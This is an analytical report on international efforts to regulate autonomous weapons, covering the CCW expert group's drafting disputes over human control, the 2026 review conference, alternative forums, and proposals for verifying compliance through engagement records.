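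Still, the body works by consensus, so two delegations cannot delete anything unless the others accept the result. The others may accept it only because they prefer it to having no report. On 3 September Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for moving forward and Belgium said it could not be diluted any further, but neither country blocked the weaker text two days later.

The December text does not require a person to review every target a weapon identifies before the attack. Under such a rule, the weapon would no longer select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would not be autonomous as paragraph 25 describes it, and the rule would amount to a ban on the weapons the text was meant to regulate. The text does ask for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly concerning the effects of a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions.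 On 1 September, Italy's delegate described a similar provision in the current draft, and the Post probably meant this provision when it reported the loss of human review of targets. If so, the provision that disappeared required a human legal assessment of how the weapon's targeting would work in its setting, which is a real loss but a smaller one than the headlines implied.

The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not answer the Post's questions. The reasons that follow come from earlier public sessions, so they explain some of the deletions better than others. They explain very little about why the reference to ethical considerations was deleted. India, which sided with the United States on several other points, told the group on 1 September that this reference was important and worth keeping.

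According to 谭, some of the deleted language, including a requirement to use human judgement in verifying autonomous weapons, resembles the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. The United States may therefore have objected less to the practices than to an international text that prescribes them. But Trump had ordered a rewrite of the directive in June, so the Pentagon may drop the similar language too.

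### Is control a legal standard?

The central legal argument was whether human control is a duty in itself or only a means of obeying the law. Türkiye told the group on 1 September that human control over the use of force is not a rule of customary international law. For such a rule to exist, states must follow a practice consistently and believe the law requires it, and Türkiye thought the practice was still forming. But it fully supported human control as a policy, according to the United Nations transcript. Three days later it said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

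The United States took a similar view. Its delegate said that control and human judgement are parts of complying with IHL but "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". He argued that militaries have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that those controls carry out judgements people made earlier. This is close to the engineering argument that autonomous control is a form of human control.

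Czechia made the same distinction between means and standard and added a limit. In its view, people can exercise indirect control by setting a target profile, an area or conditions for ending an attack, but they cannot hand the legal judgement to another autonomous system. Software may classify an object as a tank, but a human has to decide whether the law permits attacking tanks there.

The distinction affects how a supervisor would judge an attack. Suppose a commander launches a weapon with no way to recall it, and it destroys only enemy radars. If human control is an independent duty, the commander may have broken it even though the attack harmed no civilians. If control is only a means, the launch was lawful as long as the commander had good reason to expect that result. A supervisor applying the first view can start by checking whether the weapon had a recall function, while one applying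 the second has to reconstruct what the commander knew.

Türkiye is probably right about current customary law, since governments have failed for more than a decade to agree on what human control means. But its argument is only about existing law and gives no reason to reject the new rule that supporters of a treaty want.

Delegates also disagreed about which law the text should mention. The July draft required weapons to comply with IHL, and in August the Chair widened this to "international law, in particular" IHL. Portugal pointed out that human rights law, international criminal law and the law on state responsibility also apply in war. Türkiye and Russia wanted IHL alone. The US delegate worried that the wider wording might suggest that control had a legal status derived from other bodies of law. He proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the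 CCW's preamble, which Switzerland, India and South Korea either supported or were willing to consider. The Chair used the preamble's language in the draft of 3 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report refers only to IHL, which is narrower than the compromise the United States proposed.

### When does a human have to judge?

In August the Chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Some delegations had told him that putting "human" directly before "control" was ambiguous. South Korea and India accepted the new order, and the United States welcomed it, because the group had never agreed on the term "human control".

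Portugal objected that readers could take the new phrase to allow control without a human in the loop. Egypt also objected, arguing that people first judge whether an attack is lawful, and control then puts that judgement into effect. If control comes first, Egypt argued, a state might claim compliance because the weapon has good technical controls, and treat human judgement as an afterthought. Egypt said it would rather admit that more work was needed than accept a text without substance.

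To balance the change, the Chair added a sentence stating that humans exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with IHL. The United States objected that existing law does not require a specific determination of legality, and that making one is not always possible. New Zealand and Austria objected that the condition was too easy to meet, because a single determination before launch might be enough.

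Ireland proposed a replacement that would require people, however they exercise control, to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with international humanitarian law, and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland reasoned that a judgement made before launch means less the longer the weapon operates.

Suppose the refugees in the earlier example stop beside the enemy radar five hours after launch. Under the Chair's wording, the commander might meet the requirement by having found the hillside empty before launch. Under Ireland's wording, the commander must still be able to respond to the refugees' arrival, for instance by recalling the weapon.

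Germany liked the proposal but wanted to drop "throughout the operation of the system", which it thought might imply constant oversight. Ireland said the phrase did not mean that. Without it, though, a commander might comply despite being able to stop the weapon only before launch. Keeping or dropping the phrase may therefore determine whether a military can use weapons that nobody can recall, and could affect more weapons than the order of "control" and "judgement".

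Switzerland asked for a requirement that would be easier to check. States would have to make a human assessment beforehand and also carry out the technical and operational measures that put it into effect. This led states to argue about whether the measures were a list of options. The United States doubted that limits on changing parameters and a means of deactivation would always be necessary for a lawful attack. India noted that some weapons cannot be deactivated in time because of their design. Ireland answered that if the measures became merely illustrative, the text would do little more than restate IHL.

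India is right about existing weapons, but that is a poor reason to weaken the measure. Designers choose whether to include an abort command, and a state could restrict a weapon without one to places where nobody is likely to need to abort.

### Counting engagements

The Chair also proposed deleting the limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously, because the text already covered the scale of an operation. Türkiye, Italy, Germany, Spain, South Korea and Czechia supported him on 1 September. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and Mexico objected.

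Czechia made the strongest case against a cap on engagements. A system defending against many incoming missiles may have to fire many times within seconds, so the number of engagements alone is a poor guide to whether its use is lawful. Italy predicted that a cap could lead to more weapons, presumably because a force that wanted ten strikes would launch five weapons limited to two engagements each.

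Egypt called the limit one of the few safeguards in the text that people could quantify and verify. An investigator can count strikes, whereas "scale" could refer to an area, a period or a quantity of explosives.

The objections mostly concern a fixed, low limit on engagements, which the December text did not set. It listed the number of engagements as one aspect of scale that users could restrict. A commander could have allowed a hundred engagements for a ship's missile defences and only one for a drone over a village. Deleting this reference to the number of engagements therefore removed a useful check to avoid a problem the text had not created.

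### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

Some states questioned these four terms, partly because they come from engineering rather than law. On 2 September, Australia and Singapore asked the Chair to add a qualifier such as "adequately", and Singapore mentioned that the United Arab Emirates had questioned what standard the words implied. Ukraine replied that any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon, so the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense".

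Britain objected to the word "traceable" because delegates might think it meant tracing an attack back to a responsible person, which is roughly how philosophers use "tracing". The British delegate explained that in technical use it means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. She suggested referring only to explainability. The Chair kept the concepts in the draft of 3 September and clarified what they required, but acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms under IHL.

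A weapon's reliability depends on the conditions, so the critics had a point. But this is a reason to make the requirement more precise. Each state could, for instance, record the failure rate it will accept and the conditions in which it tested the weapon. If the words are removed, testers have less to apply than they would with an imprecise standard.

Other provisions can partly replace the word "predictable". Human Rights Watch reports that the final text still restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL, and a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. Traceability is harder to replace because it was the closest the drafts came to requiring records, and without records an investigator may never learn why a weapon struck a tractor.

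### What the ICRC wanted to add

In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft as a baseline and called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It also proposed two rules that would go beyond existing IHL.

One proposed rule would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A weapon would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Police might later adopt the same weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain them.

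The rule would not protect every person from autonomous weapons. A weapon that attacks tanks would remain legal even though it kills their crews, because its target profile represents a vehicle. The rule also would not cover a weapon that mistakes a group of people for a vehicle, if nobody designed or used it to be triggered by people. But the rule would prohibit the road-clearing weapon in Verdiesen's expert study if that weapon attacked fighters automatically.

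Soldiers in a trench miles from any civilian can still surrender, so a military that cites this distance answers only the worry about civilians. A state that wants an exception would also need to show that its weapon can recognise surrender, or that someone can stop the attack in time.

The other proposal would restore the limit on targets by confining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as warships and radars. The December text referred only to "military objects", which is vaguer. The restriction would exclude some lawful targets, including a bridge that an army is using or a civilian lorry it has taken over. Commanders could still attack these using weapons that rely on a person to select the target, so the restriction would mainly hinder operations where communications fail or targets appear too briefly for a person to choose them.

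Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text sets no standard beyond existing law, so its position excludes both proposals. The ICRC wanted these additions so that the text would do more than restate that law.

Both rules would be easier to check than "control and human judgement". An inspector with access to a weapon's target library could see whether it contained profiles of people or civilian lorries, without assessing what a commander was thinking. But the inspection would cover only the software installed at the time, and a unit in the field could load a different library later.

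## Which international forum could supervise states?

The elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 are not binding, and the December 2025 draft left investigations to each state's own institutions. Other states would need a forum in which to demand an explanation of how a military uses autonomous weapons. The possible forums differ in who belongs to them, how they make decisions, whether those decisions are binding, and how they could find out what a state has done.

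### How the CCW decides

The CCW is a framework convention, a short general treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. It has five protocols, including one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept, so a sixth would bind only the states that accepted it.

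The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. The first review conference suggested that interval, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Between these meetings, expert groups such as the GGE prepare texts.

The parties decide by consensus at each stage, so a text passes unless a delegation formally objects. A government can dislike a text and still let it through, as Switzerland and Belgium did in September, but a single objection blocks the text for all 128 parties. Because joining a protocol is optional, a state can block a rule that would never have applied to it.

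Defenders of consensus argue that rules on weapons achieve little unless the states with the most weapons accept them. Consensus also protects states that want stricter rules. In 2011, about 50 governments rejected a draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions because it would have permitted weapons that a separate treaty had banned three years earlier. But Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into a requirement, which gives any state that withholds agreement disproportionate leverage. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) cites her argument and notes that many other forums can settle such disputes by a vote.

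The veto covers procedure as well as substance. On 12 and 13 November 2026, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to proceed only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and any party could end that slot by complaining that an observer had become political. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer that has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States and Britain also objected.

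This is a serious weakness for a forum that might supervise states. If a CCW meeting were due to discuss an attack by one party's autonomous weapons, that party could refuse to adopt the agenda. Even if no party objects, a meeting may leave little time for questions. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

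### What happened in November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposals for a binding protocol before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028.

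Support was broad, but the published counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties, just over half, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. The legal news site Jurist reported that midway through the conference the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Løvold cites a tally of 130 countries in favour of a treaty. Because the CCW decides by consensus, an objection could still block negotiations despite this support.

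Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Once talks began, they soon moved behind closed doors, so the fullest account of the drafting comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He favours a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told each other in the corridors. He describes these changes to the expert group's proposed task:

| When | Proposed task |
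|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
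| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. A more important change had come before the one at 3:30. The treaty's supporters had already given up the presumption of a protocol in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States, so the text on the screen at 2:00 no longer included a promise of a treaty.

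The new mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, the GGE will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide only after the drafting ends. An annual meeting can adopt a protocol, as one did in 2003, so the parties would not have to wait for the next review conference, which would normally fall in 2031.

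### Was the outcome progress?

Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the conference's outcome a significant step forward. Switzerland had a stake in the conference's success because it presided, but earlier mandates lend the claim some support, since the GGE's task has grown from measures, to elements of an instrument, to an instrument. In 2021 the parties asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

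The wording also leaves more room for binding rules than the angriest reactions suggest, since neither "elaborate" nor "instrument" rules them out. In 2002 CCW parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. In 2019 the General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a treaty text in 2024.

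But those precedents differ from the present case. The cybercrime mandate named a convention as the goal, and no major military power held out against the 2003 protocol. The United States now prefers voluntary norms, and Russia contends that existing law already governs these weapons. Either can refuse to accept the text in the GGE, to adopt it at a later meeting, or to make it binding.

Critics therefore expect delay. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result an empty agreement that would drag out discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, who had doubted the whole concept of meaningful human control, said the result cast doubt on whether the negotiating framework was viable.

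The critics are right that the mandate is weak, but a stronger one would not have removed the veto. Under Schialer's proposal, the United States or Russia could still have rejected the finished protocol in 2028, although it would have been rejecting a treaty it had agreed to negotiate. Under the actual mandate, either country can truthfully say that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### Where else could states go?

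The table compares the CCW with the main alternatives.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force | Power to check conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Consensus | A protocol binds states that accept it | Reports and meetings under some protocols |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | Resolutions on weapons do not bind states, but can launch a treaty | Can request reports, inquiries and legal opinions |
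| Stand-alone treaty | States that choose to negotiate and join | Negotiators choose; a vote is possible | Binds its members | Whatever members accept, up to inspections |
| REAIM summits | Governments, companies and researchers | Each government decides whether to endorse | None | None |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | More than 50 endorsing states | Each government decides whether to endorse | None | None |
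| International Court of Justice | States that consent | Majority of the judges | Judgments bind the parties; advisory opinions do not | Can question states and weigh evidence |
| International Criminal Court | Its member states, plus some situations elsewhere | Prosecutor investigates, judges decide | Convicts individuals | Can investigate, but relies on states to cooperate |

The General Assembly has the widest membership and no veto. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). In December 2024 the Assembly's plenary had adopted an earlier resolution on these weapons by 166 to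 3, and the United States did not vote against it.

The October vote count overstates support for a treaty. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" but did not require the instrument to be binding. It also sent the question back to the CCW, the only forum where the five opponents could not be outvoted.

The UN General Assembly could also convene a conference by majority vote, let it adopt a treaty by vote, and open the treaty for signature. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, so supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. However, a vote cannot make states join a treaty. A conference under an Assembly mandate adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017 with 122 votes in favour, but no nuclear-armed state has joined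 it.

### A treaty without the major powers

Governments can also negotiate outside the UN. After a CCW conference failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to draft their own treaty, and they finished it in less than a year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007, and negotiators agreed on a ban 15 months later. The CCW, by comparison, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Shortly before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a similar process in parallel.

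Such a treaty would probably lack the United States, Russia and Israel, at least at first. Supporters reply that a ban can influence even states that never join it, by stigmatizing the weapon and shrinking its market. The landmine ban offers some evidence for this. The United States did not join but largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for many years, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared.

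The same treaty also shows how quickly restraint can weaken when members feel threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving because of the danger from Russia. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up than mines, since both sides in Ukraine want drones that keep working when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

A stand-alone treaty would still bind its members, which matters more for autonomous weapons than it did for mines because the parts and software for autonomous weapons come from many countries. If members banned transfers of weapons that could not be used lawfully, as the GGE's December 2025 text would have done, their export officials could block supplies to a manufacturer in a state that had never signed.

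Choosing between the CCW and a separate treaty partly means choosing between wide membership and strong supervision. States that support binding rules could give their own treaty a supervisory body with real powers. In the CCW, the states most reluctant to answer questions would help decide whether such a body could question them.

### Summits and declarations

REAIM, a series of conferences on responsible AI in the military domain, began in The Hague in 2023. It covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the GGE leaves out, and includes companies and researchers as well as governments. Its texts are voluntary. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not.

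The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems within well-defined uses, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Many of these measures are also on the GGE's list.

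States that endorse either arrangement can compare methods, and a ministry official may find it easier to argue for a larger testing budget after the minister has endorsed a text that calls for testing. But no state has to report what it has done, and nobody can investigate a state that breaks its word. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent UN discussions that have added another forum on the same subject. Further talks can show where governments agree, but a government can also cite its attendance as evidence of restraint.

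### Courts and inquiries

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, but only if both have accepted its authority, either in general or for disputes under a particular treaty. Neither the United States nor Russia accepts it in general, but a treaty can still give the court jurisdiction over them. Iran sued the United States under a convention on the safety of civil aviation after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. The families' lawsuit in an American court had failed.

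A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. Without one, the General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on what existing law requires. The Assembly did this for nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the court could not say whether using them would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. An opinion on autonomous weapons might settle whether human control is a legal duty in itself. Türkiye and the United States deny that it is, and the court could agree with them.

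The International Criminal Court tries individuals and cannot order a state to change its testing or its software. It could convict a commander who used an autonomous weapon to attack civilians on a member state's territory, even if the commander's own state had not joined. However, its prosecutors would find intent as hard to prove as national prosecutors do.

International human rights courts can review how a state investigated a particular strike. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Germany had properly investigated an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that a German colonel had ordered and that killed many civilians. The court found the investigation adequate. However, the court covers only its member states, and Russia ceased to be one in 2022.

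Additional Protocol I created a fact-finding commission of 15 experts, which can investigate serious violations of the law of armed conflict without a new treaty. It needs the consent of the states involved. Its only investigation so far, in 2017, concerned an explosion in eastern Ukraine that killed a paramedic working with international monitors.

The UN Human Rights Council, by contrast, can open an inquiry by majority vote. Its commission on Ukraine concluded in 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians around Kherson with short-range drones. The commission worked without Russia's cooperation, relying on interviews and on videos whose location it could verify. Operators steered those drones by live video, so the footage helped show that they had chosen to attack civilians. If software had selected the targets, the same footage might not show whether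 anyone had intended the attack or the software had made a mistake.

### What the ICRC can and cannot do

The ICRC already talks to all sides about how they fight. Under the Geneva Conventions it visits prisoners and offers its services to warring parties, and it raises suspected violations with them in private. It also proposes rules, such as those for target profiles that represent people. Governments and courts take its published interpretations of the law seriously. On 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference ended, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

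The ICRC cannot vote in the CCW, force a state to hand over a log, or punish anyone. It also keeps most of what it learns confidential, because governments would otherwise stop admitting its staff to prisons and battlefields. This makes it a poor replacement for a public forum. One of its delegates might persuade a commander to stop using a weapon near a town, and other governments might never learn of the problem.

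### Reports, meetings and inspectors

A binding rule does not by itself create a supervisor. According to a United Nations document, the CCW's protocol on mines and booby traps relies on members to report on themselves and discuss the reports at annual conferences and in a group of experts. Other members can ask about a report but cannot send anyone to check it. In November, Russia's objection was enough to stop that year's conference from carrying out even this limited review.

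The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly self-reporting can fail. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty in 1972, then violated it for nearly two decades by running a vast secret weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001. Members have exchanged annual reports since the 1980s, but only about half submit one in a typical year.

Under the landmine treaty, a member that suspects another of a breach can send it a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the members can meet and, by majority vote if necessary, send up to nine experts to the country for up to 14 days. No member has triggered such a mission. Governments seem to prefer quiet persuasion, and formally accusing a friendly state strains relations.

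The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. Members must declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Any member can also demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice. The organisation's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. In the CCW, an accused state could block an inspection with its own vote alone. As with the landmine missions, no state has yet used the power to demand an inspection.

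The organisation can act against a member that cheats. After chemical attacks in Syria, members voted in 2018 to let investigators identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Russia opposed both decisions but was outvoted. These measures came years after the first attacks, but Syria could not block the investigators' findings.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

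Chemical weapons inspectors look for physical evidence. A nerve agent requires particular ingredients and equipment, takes up storage space, and leaves traces that a laboratory can identify weeks later. Autonomy may leave no comparable evidence. The same drone, with a camera, a processor and a radio, can run either a program that sends video to a pilot and waits for a command or one that selects targets by itself. An inspector who finds only the first program cannot rule out that the unit will install the second the next day.

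Counting also works poorly for software. Inspectors can weigh 100 tonnes of a declared chemical and watch it burn, but if a state deletes a targeting program from 10,000 drones, it can reinstall it on all of them from one hidden copy.

Testing the drone does not show whether it is autonomous either. Inspectors could jam its radio and see whether it still hits a moving vehicle. If it does, the software may have selected the vehicle, or a person may have selected it before the link failed and left the drone to follow it. Only the first case fits the GGE's description of an autonomous weapon, but inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside.

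States have another reason to keep inspectors away from the software, which is that someone who knows how a weapon recognises a tank can design a decoy that fools it. A military might let foreign inspectors count its missiles, since a count does not make the missiles less effective, but still refuse to show them its recognition software.

Even full access to the software would not show whether a state had met a duty to exercise "control and human judgement", because that duty concerns what people knew and did during an operation.

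### Checking records instead of weapons

Since the hardware reveals so little, several proposals concentrate on how states use the weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep tamper-proof records of each engagement, which a treaty organisation could examine later. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. For each attack, the military records who authorised it, what that person saw, which software version the weapon ran, and where it struck.
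2. A computer calculates a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The state sends the hash to an international body within a day and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If another state later questions the attack, the military shows the record to the body's inspectors, who recalculate the hash. If the codes match, nobody has changed the record since the day of the attack.

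Inspectors could also open records at random. Suppose a military files 1,000 records in a year and 20 of them show attacks without proper authorisation. If inspectors open 100 at random, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

The scheme has two large weaknesses. A matching hash shows that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been false from the start. A military could also hide 20 unauthorised attacks by filing no record of them, and opening the records of the other 980 attacks would not reveal the hidden ones. To detect missing records, inspectors would need a separate list of attacks, drawn from satellite images, wreckage and witnesses. They could then ask the state to explain every known strike that had no matching hash. Refusing to answer such a precise question would itself be informative.

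Incident reporting would require less of states. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, and their naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters. Horowitz and Scharre suggested in 2021 that states could make a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Rivals might accept one because each fears that the other's machine will start a fight by mistake. Such an agreement would be much less useful for protecting civilians, because a state whose drone strikes a remote village has little reason to report it, and the victims would not be represented at the meetings.

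States could also exchange their practices for reviewing new weapons, as the December 2025 text encourages. This could help the many governments that have no known review procedure. But a description of how lawyers review weapons does not show what they found about a particular weapon, or whether commanders respected the conditions they set.

### Who could put a question to a state?

The REAIM summits, the Political Declaration and exchanges of review practices give states places to talk, but they fall far short of an accountability forum in Bovens's sense because a state can stay silent without breaking any commitment. An instrument that the GGE finishes in 2028 would have the same weakness if the parties made it voluntary.

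A sixth CCW protocol with annual reports would allow only limited supervision. Members could question a state's report in front of other governments, which would make some officials uncomfortable, but that state could block any finding against it. Secured logs and incident reports would give members evidence but no power to act on it.

A treaty with a clarification procedure like the Mine Ban Treaty's would oblige a state to answer questions about its compliance. A treaty with a body like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could also let members vote on whether a state had complied and suspend its rights. If the treaty gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, the court could issue binding rulings. No government has put a detailed plan for an inspectorate before the CCW. The proposals that states debated in November concerned a mandate to negotiate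 rules and did not settle who would check compliance.

States have not used their powers under the landmine and chemical weapons treaties to have an accused state inspected, which suggests that supervision should not depend entirely on accusations. A supervisory body could examine a fixed share of records every year, as chemical inspectors visit declared factories, and question a state without waiting for another to accuse it. This would require members to file honest records during a war, and the states that now use these weapons most have shown no sign of agreeing to do so.

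## Where do the views disagree, and which disagreements matter?

Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines an AI-enabled Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and sends its operators a request for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator still hasn't decided. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

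An engineer would start with the software's default. The drone requested permission but was set to proceed if no one replied, so the operator's hesitation had no effect, even if the operator hesitated because something looked wrong. The manufacturer, and the testers who accepted this default, would be accountable. The remedy would be software that fires only when someone approves, plus trials of how well it recognises people near a vehicle.

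Socio-technical writers would ask who knew about the default. A campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, perhaps without realising that it could strike without the operator's answer. The operator may have believed that silence meant no. Responsibility would fall on the planner, the designers and whoever trained the operator. The remedy would be to ensure they all understand the firing mode, and to use the drone only where operators have more than fifteen seconds to answer.

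Governance writers would ask which body could make all these people explain themselves, and whether legal reviewers had ever seen the default. They would also want answers from the officials who approved the weapon. They would propose an independent inquiry with access to the drone's logs and the power to suspend its automatic firing mode.

| View | Where control sits | When people exercise it | How to test it | How it fails |
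|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The weapon's limits, interface and stop command | Mostly before launch | Trials that measure failure rates | The weapon meets a situation nobody specified |
| Socio-technical | The people, machines and procedures together | From design to the strike | Exercises that show who knows what and can act on it | Everyone assumes that someone else has checked |
| Governance | Institutions that can question and sanction those people | Beforehand through rules, afterwards through review | Whether an outside body gets answers and changes conduct | The institution is slow, uninformed or ignored |

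A military could adopt all three remedies, so the views are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest. The harder disagreements to settle are about what control is for, who judges it, how exactly to define it, and whether the law already requires it.

### Would a weapon that makes fewer mistakes need less control?

Suppose human crews wrongly kill five civilians in every 100 strikes, and an autonomous weapon used against the same targets wrongly kills two. Insisting on a human crew would then mean three more wrongful deaths per 100 strikes. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites several lawyers, including Eric Jensen, Marco Sassòli and Michael Schmitt, who think autonomous weapons might come to obey the law as well as people do, or better. On this reasoning, the law might even require the use of autonomous weapons.

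The argument fits the practical character of international humanitarian law, which applies the same rules to an aggressor and its victim because unequal rules would probably lead to more suffering. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the related point that machines feel no fear or anger and can be programmed to be slower to shoot than a frightened soldier. But he called the technical problems "daunting" and did not assume that anyone would solve them.

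Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a better average does not mean a better decision in every situation. Image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would easily catch. The comparison should therefore include a third option, the weapon with a person checking it. If the checker caught half the weapon's mistakes, wrongful deaths in the example would fall from two to one. That assumes the checker has enough time and resists automation bias, which the Patriot crews did not manage.

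So far this is a factual dispute that trials could settle for a particular weapon in particular conditions. A low error rate would justify less live supervision but not less control overall, because someone would still have to measure the rate, keep the weapon in the conditions where it holds, and notice when it changes.

### The dignity argument

Some critics would still object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons performed better. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) reports that the ICRC has distinguished objections based on the limits of technology from ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. The main ethical objection appeals to human dignity and has several versions.

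One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine cannot understand or value the life it takes, so it treats a person as an object. Peter Asaro argues that justice depends on human reason and that people cannot delegate it to an automated process. Robert Sparrow argues that even enemies must acknowledge each other as persons, and that when a machine selects the target, nobody decides whether that person should die. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he concedes that the case for calling these weapons "evil in themselves" has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but he considers it strong enough to demand a prohibition.

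Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to rely more on human dignity than on the danger to civilians, because engineers may one day reduce that danger. An argument based only on civilians also implies that using autonomous weapons against soldiers is acceptable.

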